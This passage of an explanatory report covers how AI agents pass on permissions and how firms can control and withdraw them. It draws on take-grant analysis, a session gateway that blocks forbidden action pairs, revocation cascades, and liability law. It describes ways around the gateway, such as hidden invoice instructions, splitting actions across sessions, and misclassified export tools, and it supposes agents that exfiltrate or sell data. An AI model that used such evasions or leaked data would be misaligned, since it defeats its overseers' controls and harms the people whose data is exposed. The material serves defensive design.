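Suppose A may read the invoices and has "grant" over B, while B's sub-agent S has "take" over B. S can gain permission to read the invoices in two steps, because A can grant it to B and S can then take it from B.

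A less obvious case arises if A has "take" over B instead of "grant". The firm might have set this up so that A could collect B's finished work, and it looks as though permissions could only move from B to A. But they can also move the other way:

1. B creates a shared folder and holds "take" and "grant" over it.
2. A takes B's "grant" permission over the folder.
3. A grants the folder permission to read the invoices.
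4. B takes that permission from the folder.

When both agents cooperate, permissions can pass between them whichever way the arrow points and whether it is labelled "take" or "grant". Bishop calls a largest possible group of agents connected by such arrows an island. Every member of an island can obtain any permission that another member holds. If all such connections in a system run directly between agents, the check only requires finding the islands. Islands can also be joined through passive objects such as folders, and Bishop gives the exact conditions.

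A need not cooperate deliberately, since a hidden instruction in an invoice might cause it to carry out its part in these steps. Bishop also covers theft, in which nobody who holds a permission gives it away. To steal a permission, a thief must be able to get "take" over someone who holds it. The firm should therefore ensure that no outside agent can get "take" over any agent that reads invoices.

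None of these four rules covers the danger from B's email. When B sends an invoice to an outsider, the outsider's permissions do not change, so a permission check would correctly show that the outsider can never read the invoice server. Bishop uses separate rules for how information moves. Under the "pass" rule, if B can read a file and write to a mailbox, whoever reads the mailbox can learn what is in the file. To protect its invoices, a firm has to check where information can go as well as who can get permissions.

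### Rules that a program can check in advance

The firm's choice of rules determines whether a program can check them. Bishop reports two further results on the access matrix, both for systems where nothing can ever delete a permission, agent or resource. No algorithm can answer the safety question in every case if commands may make two tests, but such an algorithm exists if each command makes only one. In a separate model, a program can always answer the question if no new agent has more permissions than its creator and types of agent cannot create one another in a circle. Attenuation therefore also makes rules easier to analyse.

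The meta-permission the firm wrote for A is simple enough to check by hand. It covers one permission, allows at most two grants in a row and lets only the firm's own agents make the second one. If the same conditions apply to both grants, there are only four kinds of chain to check: from A to another of the firm's agents, from A to an outside agent, and from A through another of the firm's agents to a third one or to an outside agent. None of them ends with an agent whose operator has not signed the confidentiality terms, as long as no agent can edit the list of signatories. Checking would be much harder if agents could create new roles, write rules for other agents or set up new agents with permissions of their own.

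Tomašev and colleagues recommend writing permission rules as code, so that organisations can verify mathematically, before deployment, that a large number of grants does not break the system's safety requirements. They do not specify a language for the rules. Harrison and colleagues' result implies that the language must be limited for the verification to always give an answer.

Progent, the system that writes a policy for each task, now includes a tool of this kind. According to Muruaga, it uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. When somebody changes an agent's policy, the solver checks whether the change narrows or expands what the agent may do. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's permissions and requires approval for changes that expand them. If the firm lowered A's payment limit from $5,000 to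 $4,000 but also added a new payee, this would count as an expansion, because A could now make a payment it couldn't before.

This would stop an agent's permissions from growing unnoticed through a series of small edits. Progent's guarantee, however, concerns one agent's policy over time. Progent would flag the change if B were given email, but whoever approved it would still have to notice that B could already read invoices.

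### Refusing a combination when an agent acts

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* design compares requests with the declared purpose of a session, and it can also reject a dangerous combination of actions after both permissions have been granted. A gateway records each type of action that agents perform in a session, and the policy lists forbidden pairs, such as reading confidential data and sending messages outside. B could hold both permissions and use either, but if it read an invoice at 14:05, the gateway would refuse its email at 14:20, and if it sent the email first, the gateway would refuse to let it read the invoice.

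Delegation cannot remove a forbidden pair. When A delegates to B, B gets only the resources, actions and types of data that both A's permissions and B's role allow, but it inherits every prohibition from both:

X(B) = X(A) ∪ X(B's role).

The record covers the whole session, so B could not get around the rule by reading the invoices itself and asking its sub-agent to send them. The policy can also forbid sequences of three or more actions. In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent read confidential data, wrote it somewhere else and then sent it through an internal channel. No two of these actions formed a forbidden pair, but the gateway blocked the sequence of three.

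The design also gives each session budgets that agents cannot raise. These budgets limit the depth of delegation, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of domains, the amount of computing and the total "blast radius", a score for how much harm the use of a resource could do. Whatever one agent uses is no longer available to later agents. Suppose the firm sets a blast radius of 0.5 for the session and A uses 0.2. B can then use only resources that score 0.3 or less, so it might get the Hungarian invoices (0.25) but not the whole archive (0.9).

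Muruaga proves that if, for every forbidden outcome, X contains at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires, then no sequence of permitted actions can lead to any of those outcomes. This is because an agent would have to perform both actions in the pair to reach the outcome, and the gateway would refuse whichever came later.

The proof relies on three assumptions that can be hard to satisfy. First, X must be complete, so somebody has to think of every bad outcome and classify every tool correctly. In a test with 400 attack tools, two kinds of tool for exporting data got past the gateway because they had been misclassified as tools for writing. Second, the gateway must handle requests one at a time. If it checked B's request to read and the sub-agent's request to send at the same moment, neither action would be in the record yet, and both would pass. Third, X must stay the same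 throughout the session.

Muruaga measured the effect of an incomplete X. On the 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent, every attack succeeded without the gateway and none succeeded with a complete X. When Muruaga removed one pair from X, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. The perfect score largely follows from the theorem, since Muruaga knew which attacks X had to cover, so the 39.9% better indicates what a firm would risk by forgetting something. In the four office settings of AgentDojo, three to seven forbidden pairs and up to eight longer sequences were enough, which is few enough for an expert to write and review.

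An attacker can also spread the two actions over different sessions. B could read the invoices on Monday and send the email on Tuesday, when the new session's record would be empty. Muruaga tested this attack and the gateway let it through, as expected from its design. To prevent it, the firm would need a record that followed B, or preferably the data, from one session to the next.

The rule also blocks the legitimate job M intended, because B must read an invoice before asking a supplier about an illegible word. The person who starts the session can exempt a pair of actions by declaring both part of the task, but the theorem then no longer covers that pair. It would be safer for B to send its question to M, which cannot open the invoices, and for M to forward it to the supplier. M would still need a way to check that the question did not contain an invoice.

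### Withdrawing one of two grants

Once the firm learns that a combination is dangerous, it has to withdraw one of the grants. This becomes complicated when agents have passed the permission on. Suppose that, for another job, the firm allows onward grants of 50 scanned invoices. F, its archive agent, may read them as well as A, and these grants follow:

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | A lets B read the scans |
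| 14:05 | B lets its sub-agent S read them |
| 14:10 | S lets T, a proofreading agent, read them |
| 14:20 | F separately lets S read them |

At 14:30, A withdraws its grant to B. B should lose access, but S has the permission from both B and F. The simplest rule, a tree cascade, cuts off B and everyone who received the permission through B, so S and T would lose access even though F has not withdrawn its grant to S.

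SQL's REVOKE command can cascade more carefully. In the version that Griffiths and Wade designed for System R, the database behaves as if the withdrawn grant had never existed. Without A's grant, B could not have granted access to S, so B's grant disappears. S keeps its access because F also granted it, at 14:20. But T loses access, because S made its grant to T at 14:10, when it would have had nothing to pass on.

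Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that ignores the order of the grants. An agent keeps a permission as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from the owner. If G is the graph of all grants and e is the withdrawn one, the agents that lose access are

reach(G) − reach(G without e),

where reach(G) is the set of agents that some path connects to the owner. Here that set is A, B, F, S and T before the withdrawal, and A, F, S and T after it. Only B loses access.

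| Rule | Agents that lose access |
|---|---|
| Tree cascade | B, S and T |
| System R's cascade | B and T |
| VERA | B |

VERA's rule causes the least disruption, and it is the best choice if A withdrew the grant only because B had finished its work. It would be a bad choice if A had discovered that B's operator was selling data, because S belongs to the same operator and could still read the scans. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawing all of an agent's or an organisation's permissions suits other purposes, such as responding to a stolen key. The extent of a withdrawal should therefore depend on the reason for it.

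The firm can also leave agents with access they should have lost if it handles withdrawals separately. If it withdrew only F's grant to S, nobody would lose access, because S would still have B's. If it withdrew only A's grant to B, only B would lose access, because S would still have F's. If it withdrew both at once, B, S and T should all lose access. But software that works out each withdrawal on the original graph and combines the results would cut off only B. Liu and colleagues tried 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on random graphs, and this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

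They also recorded delegations in test workflows built with LangGraph and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. The tree cascade gave the same result as VERA's rule in only 35.7% of them. A cascade that stopped at the boundary of one organisation matched the rule in 49.0%, but it left some agents with access in all 880 cases where the effects should have crossed that boundary. The firm would have this problem if its records listed B but not S or T. The researchers designed the workflows themselves, so these percentages do not measure how often firms would encounter such cases.

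VERA treats grants as alternatives, any one of which is enough. But when an external verifier must approve access, B needs both A's grant and the verifier's approval. If the verifier withdrew its approval, VERA's rule could leave B with access through A's grant. Liu and colleagues say that rules requiring several parties need a different calculation.

News of a withdrawal also takes time to spread, which their system does not try to solve. They suggest estimating the number of actions that an agent could still perform as

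v × (cache time + delivery time),

where v is the number of actions per minute. If B reads six invoices a minute, the server remembers an earlier approval for five minutes and the notice takes one minute to arrive, B could read another 36 invoices after A withdraws the grant.

### Cancelling tokens automatically

Tomašev and colleagues propose automatically withdrawing permissions from agents that lose reputation or behave suspiciously, which would immediately invalidate active tokens "across the delegation chain". This would be faster than having an employee withdraw them, and speed matters because B can read several invoices a minute. But they do not specify whether A would lose its tokens too, or only B and the agents after it. If A did, an alarm about a translator could stop the firm from paying its suppliers.

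False alarms are likely to outnumber genuine ones if misconduct is rare. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 jobs involve a dishonest agent, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 1% of the honest jobs. It would raise 18 genuine alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 15% of the agents it cut off would be dishonest.

Cancelling might still be worthwhile. If it prevents a loss of $2,000 when the alarm is genuine and wastes a $300 job when it is false, the average benefit is about $306 and the average cost $254. But if B has already read half the invoices when the alarm goes off, cancelling might prevent only $1,000 of the loss. The average benefit then falls to $153, and the firm would do better to let B continue. The cost rises if B serves several clients, or if a tree cascade also stops agents that have permission from elsewhere.

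The firm could reduce the cost by suspending B instead of cancelling its tokens. If a ten-minute pause cost only $30, suspending B would be worthwhile in both cases, provided somebody could investigate quickly. Frequent false alarms would make investigators less careful, just as frequent permission prompts do to approvers.

An attacker could trigger an alarm deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues list "reputation sabotage" among the threats to their system: a client gives an agent genuine work and then falsely reports that it failed. If cancellation were automatic, D, the rival translation agent, could interrupt all of B's current jobs by hiring B through a few false clients and reporting failures. A drop in reputation alone should therefore lead to a suspension at most, and a full cancellation should require evidence that D cannot fabricate, such as a record in the firm's own server log of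 B trying to open forbidden files.

In the same paper, Tomašev and colleagues propose withdrawing the credentials of agents confirmed to be malicious and repeating the process along their delegation chains. Confirmation is a better standard for permanent cancellation than suspicion. Reputation, like AgentCap's trust score, would miss a translator that does good work but secretly sells the invoices.

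### What withdrawal leaves behind

Even a justified and immediate withdrawal may not stop work that is already under way. Suppose B gives the mail server a message at 14:25 to send at 15:00. The firm withdraws B's permission at 14:30, and B confirms that it has stopped. If the server checked the permission only when it accepted the message, the message will still go out.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, examine signals that a firm might mistake for proof that everything has stopped. Three of them apply to B:

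| What the firm observes | What this establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| B confirms the cancellation | B's system accepted the request or tried to act on it | Work that B handed to others continues |
| B's program ends | One program has stopped | Scheduled jobs and queued messages run elsewhere |
| The issuer cancels B's token | Servers that check with the issuer refuse that token | Tokens derived from it, or requests already accepted, still take effect |

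In their remedy, the firm first blocks new grants that rely on the withdrawn permission. Then every server that can produce a protected effect, such as the mail server, sets up what Zhu and Wang call a fence. From then on, the server refuses any action that depends on the old permission, including actions it accepted earlier but has not yet carried out. The servers also have to account for every message between them, because a message in transit would not appear in either server's list of unfinished work.

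S raises a further difficulty because it has permission from both B and F. Zhu and Wang would let S continue its work only after the system explicitly reassigned that work to F's grant. Otherwise S could finish a job for B while appearing to work for F. VERA determines that S may still read the scans, but the reassignment determines which of its unfinished jobs may go ahead.

In a small simulation without real outside services, a scheduled action still went through in three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the permission. Two runs that also used the fence blocked the action, as did two more that tested a restart and a leftover process. These tests show that the mechanism can work as designed, but they don't measure how many companies would install it.

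The system reports that the old permission can still have an effect, that it no longer can, or that the answer is unknown. The answer is unknown if a server fails to reply, however long the firm waits, or if a service offers no way to check what it is doing. If B ran on its operator's own servers, "unknown" would probably be the best answer the firm could get.

B also keeps whatever it has already copied. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can survive the loss of access to its source, which applies to B's translations as well as its copies of the invoices. B's operator could promise to delete them, but the firm couldn't reliably confirm the deletion. The firm can, however, use the invoice server's log to see which invoices B opened before the withdrawal. If B opened 120 of the 186, the firm can warn the suppliers on those invoices that someone may use their bank details for fraud.

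## Who answers for a bad grant

Suppose the company that operates B sells the bank details it copied, and fraudsters use them to take $50,000 from the suppliers. The suppliers want compensation, and the firm wants somebody else to pay. Neither can recover anything from A or B. Kolt (2026) notes in *Governing AI Agents* that under the usual American rules, only a person, an organisation or another entity that can hold rights and incur obligations can act for somebody else in law.

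An appeals court recently took a similar view of software. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI assistant uses Amazon's website on customers' behalf, under a US law on computer access. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that in August the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court did not decide whether Perplexity might have to pay for harm the assistant causes.

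The parties to a legal dispute are therefore the firm, the translation company that operates B and the scanning company that operates C. Since the firm runs A itself, A's grant to B is legally the firm's own disclosure to the translation company. If the firm instead hires a bookkeeping company that runs A, the bookkeeping company is a delegate, and the law has long limited what a delegate may pass on.

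### The rule that a delegate may not delegate

Lawyers call this rule *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate). It belongs to the law of agency, in which an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, the "principal", as the bookkeeper does for the firm.

Kolt describes two exceptions. An agent may appoint a subagent if something the principal said or did gives the agent good reason to believe the principal consents. It may also do so in an emergency, when it cannot reach the principal and must protect the principal's interests. The second exception would not cover the Hungarian invoices, which can wait until morning. It might cover a single letter that appeared to threaten to cut off the firm's electricity at midnight, if nobody at the firm answered the phone.

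Both exceptions fit AI agents poorly. The first depends on what the agent reasonably believes, and Kolt points out that establishing what an AI agent believes is hard and controversial. The bookkeeper's staff may have no belief about the translation company either, because they have never heard of it. A written meta-permission from the firm would avoid the question.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the modern version of the rule. The Restatement summarises American case law, and courts often follow it although it is not a statute. Under section 3.15, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual authority, which comes from what the principal has communicated to the agent, or apparent authority, which comes from what the principal has led outsiders to believe.

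Suppose the firm privately tells the bookkeeper not to share invoices, but tells contractors on its website that the bookkeeper "arranges all our document work". The translation company could reasonably believe that the bookkeeper may hire it, and the firm might then owe it a fee. The bookkeeper would answer to the firm for breaking its duty to stay within its actual authority. A claim on A's agent card would not have the same effect unless the firm was responsible for it, because the belief must be traceable to the principal.

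*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that principals who want to escape liability usually argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its limits. A limit that only the firm and the bookkeeper knew about is a weak defence against an outsider who relied on appearances. The bookkeeper may still appear to have authority after the firm withdraws it, so the firm should tell the translation company when it cancels A's tokens.

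### The subagent's acts and the careless choice

Under the definition in section 3.15, an agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the translation company sells the bank details, the firm can therefore claim against the bookkeeper, even if the bookkeeper chose the company carefully.

The suppliers are in a different position because, under Section 2351 of the California Civil Code, an agent is not responsible to third persons for the acts of a lawfully appointed subagent. The suppliers could sue the translation company, but they could not make the bookkeeper pay for the theft merely because it had appointed that company. The firm would not automatically have to pay either. An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, but the American Law Institute defines an employee as an agent whose manner of working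 the principal controls or may control. A translation company that decides how to do its own work would not normally be an employee.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes vicarious liability, which is for someone else's acts, from negligent supervision, which is the principal's own fault. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement, a principal is also liable to third parties for harm caused by its own negligence in choosing an agent.

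If the firm ran A and let it choose B from an agent card alone, the suppliers could cite against the firm Tang and colleagues' finding that models chose little better than at random from exaggerated descriptions. The firm might reply that it had limited A to translators who had signed its terms. A court would have to decide whether that was reasonable care for bank details.

The bookkeeper could reduce its liability by recommending the translation company and letting the firm hire it directly. The translation company would then not be the bookkeeper's subagent, and the bookkeeper would answer only for the care it took in making the recommendation.

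### Article 28 as a meta-permission

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) has a more specific rule for personal data, which would include the name and bank account of a supplier who trades alone, but not a limited company's account. Under the regulation, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and a processor is a company that handles it on the controller's behalf. Here the firm is the controller, and a bookkeeper that runs A for it is a processor.

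Article 28(2) requires a processor to get the controller's prior written authorisation, either specific or general, before engaging another processor. With specific authorisation, the controller approves each company by name. GDPRLocal's *What is a sub-processor under GDPR* describes this as giving the most oversight and the most paperwork. With general authorisation, the processor chooses, but the chapter *Controller and processor* requires it to tell the controller about any company it intends to add or replace, so that the controller can object. Under the firm's rule for A, specific authorisation corresponds to listing eligible recipients by name, and general authorisation to letting the delegator choose, subject to the owner's veto.

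Under Article 28(4), a processor that engages another must bind it by contract to the same data protection obligations. If the second processor fails to meet them, the first remains fully liable to the controller.

| Grant | Companies involved | What Article 28 requires |
|---|---|---|
| A, run by the firm, lets the firm's archive agent read invoices | The firm | Nothing, since there is no processor |
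| A, run by the firm, lets B read them | The firm and the translation company | Sufficient guarantees from the translation company, and a contract with it |
| A, run by the bookkeeper, lets B read them | The firm, the bookkeeper and the translation company | The firm's written authorisation, and the same obligations for the translation company |
| B lets its own sub-agent read them | The translation company | Nothing new, unless the sub-agent runs on another company's servers |
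| B lets C read them | The translation company and the scanning company | The firm's written authorisation, and the same obligations for the scanning company |

A depth limit counts grants between one company's own programs, but the article doesn't, because it concerns companies rather than programs. The article also covers companies that a depth limit might miss. If B's sub-agent runs on a rented cloud server, for example, the hosting company is probably another processor, even though no agent has made a grant to it.

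Article 28(4) also gives the translation company a reason to choose its subcontractor carefully. Suppose the scanning company leaks the 50 scans, and the firm has to pay $50,000 to suppliers who trade alone. The firm can recover that sum from the translation company. If the translation company can then recover only $5,000 from the scanning company, it loses the other $45,000. Without such a rule, most of the harm from its choice would fall on others. If the translation company can't pay, for example because it goes bankrupt, the firm bears the loss.

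Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the rules by deciding for itself what to use the data for is treated as a controller for that use, according to GDPRLocal. If the translation company sold the data, it would therefore be responsible for the sale in its own right.

The right to object is useful only if somebody has time to use it. A may find B at 13:55 and schedule B to start at 14:00. A firm that relies on general authorisation would have to review the notice in five minutes or make A wait. For agents that find contractors as they work, a list of companies approved in advance seems more workable.

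Article 28 does not make the invoice server refuse a request, so the firm still needs tokens and a gateway. Some designers want one document to serve as both the legal agreement and the technical control. Racioppi modelled Mandato's signed mandates on the Italian law of delegation, but acknowledges that their legal effect is not settled.

### Whether an approval relieves the delegator

If a verifier approved the grant to B before the leak, the bookkeeper will argue that it did what the firm asked and that the verifier made the mistake.

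If the verifier had power to consent on the firm's behalf, its approval could give the bookkeeper the authority to appoint the translation company. That authority would not release the bookkeeper from responsibility, because Section 3.15 and Article 28(4) both make the first company answer for the second even when the appointment was proper. On this reading, the bookkeeper still has to compensate the firm.

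The bookkeeper has a better argument against a claim that it chose carelessly, because submitting the choice to a competent, independent check is evidence of care. Similarly, under Article 28(5) of the GDPR, an approved certification can help demonstrate that a processor offers sufficient guarantees, but under Article 42(4) it does not reduce the responsibility of the controller or processor. The two companies could also agree in their contract that the firm bears the risk after an approval, though this would not bind the suppliers.

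An approval should count for less if the proposal was misleading. Under an American Law Institute rule, a principal can consent to an act by its agent that would otherwise be disloyal, such as passing on confidential information for a third party's purposes. The consent is valid only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed the material facts that it knew or should have known would affect the principal's judgement. If A had read that B mishandled an earlier client's files but left this out of its proposal, the firm could argue by analogy that its approval was invalid.

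It would have to show what A had read. Bucci and Lu recommend recording the basis for authorising each action and being able to reconstruct who made each decision along the chain. Without these records, the firm might be able to prove the leak but not whether the bookkeeper, the verifier or the translation company was at fault.

### What the verifier owes the owner

A verifier that the firm hired owes it whatever their contract requires, which would normally include reasonable care. If the bookkeeper hired the verifier, the firm may have no contract to rely on. The firm's claim against the verifier is weaker still if the translation company bought a certificate and showed it to everyone.

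Article 43(4) of the GDPR makes certification bodies responsible for assessing applicants properly. But Article 82 provides for compensation from controllers and processors, so a firm that relied on a bad certificate would probably have to claim under national law.

English courts have been reluctant to impose liability in a comparable situation. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor from a ship classification society let a damaged ship sail after temporary repairs. It sank, and the cargo owners sued the society. The House of Lords held that the society owed them no duty of care, partly because such a duty would upset how shipping law already divided risk between shipowners and cargo owners.

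The firm might do better under American law. Under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a business that carelessly supplies false information can be liable to the limited group it meant to guide, if they justifiably relied on it and lost money. The case for a duty is stronger against a verifier that approves access to 186 listed invoices than against a company that issues general certificates, because the verifier knows exactly whose data is at stake. How a court would decide is uncertain. In the Perplexity case, the judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on assigning responsibility for AI agents.

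Making verifiers pay for their misses would also raise their prices. In the earlier invented example, 5% of translators are unsuitable, the verifier misses 10% of those, and a bad grant of all 10,000 invoices loses $20,000. A verifier liable for every miss would expect to pay 0.05 × 0.1 × $20,000 = $100 per check, so its fee would rise from $10 to at least $110. For the 200 Hungarian invoices, where the loss is $2,000, the fee would rise to $20. The firm would in effect be buying insurance, which may be worthwhile if neither the bookkeeper nor the translation company could afford to pay. Liability for careless misses alone would cost less, but the firm would have to prove carelessness.

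### A proposed public registry

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a public record of what an AI agent may do. The record would depend on a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Current law provides for neither the record nor the A-corp. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued, so a victim could trace an AI system's actions to an entity with assets and to that entity's human owners.

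The registry would list each A-corp, its owners and the public keys of the agents that act for it. It could also state limits on each agent's authority, such as the types of asset it may deal in, the largest sum it may commit and when its authority ends. A counterparty would check the agent's signature and these limits before dealing with it, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) has the related aim of letting third parties confirm automatically that an AI agent is authorised, instead of relying on appearances.

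If the bookkeeper were an A-corp, the translation company could look up A in the registry and see whether it had authority to share invoices. This would settle many disputes about apparent authority, because nobody could reasonably believe that A had a power the registry ruled out. The firm could also publish its meta-permission there. Arbel and colleagues' example limits concern transactions, so the registry would need a further entry listing which permissions an agent may pass on, and to whom.

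But this check protects B's operator from a delegator that lacks authority, whereas the firm needs protection from a bad recipient. By looking up B, the firm would learn who owned it and whom to sue, but not whether B translates well or keeps files confidential.

Arbel and colleagues expect incentives to improve the choices made inside an A-corp. The AI systems in charge would share permissions carefully, because after a mistake the A-corp could lose money and computing power it needs for its goals, and careless A-corps would eventually run out of both. This works only if the A-corp bears the loss. When invoices leak, the suppliers suffer first, and the A-corp loses nothing unless the suppliers find out and win compensation.

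Arbel and colleagues also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, because accident victims never choose whom they deal with, dishonest agents can present false credentials, and some businesses would rather not know. Arbel and colleagues want the law to require agents to register before they take economically significant actions and businesses to check their credentials. The penalties might include joint liability for businesses that fail to check. A translation company that accepted the invoices without looking up A could share liability for the harm. The firm would have to look up B too, but if B's registration was valid, the firm would have met this duty even if B's operator turned out to be a thief.
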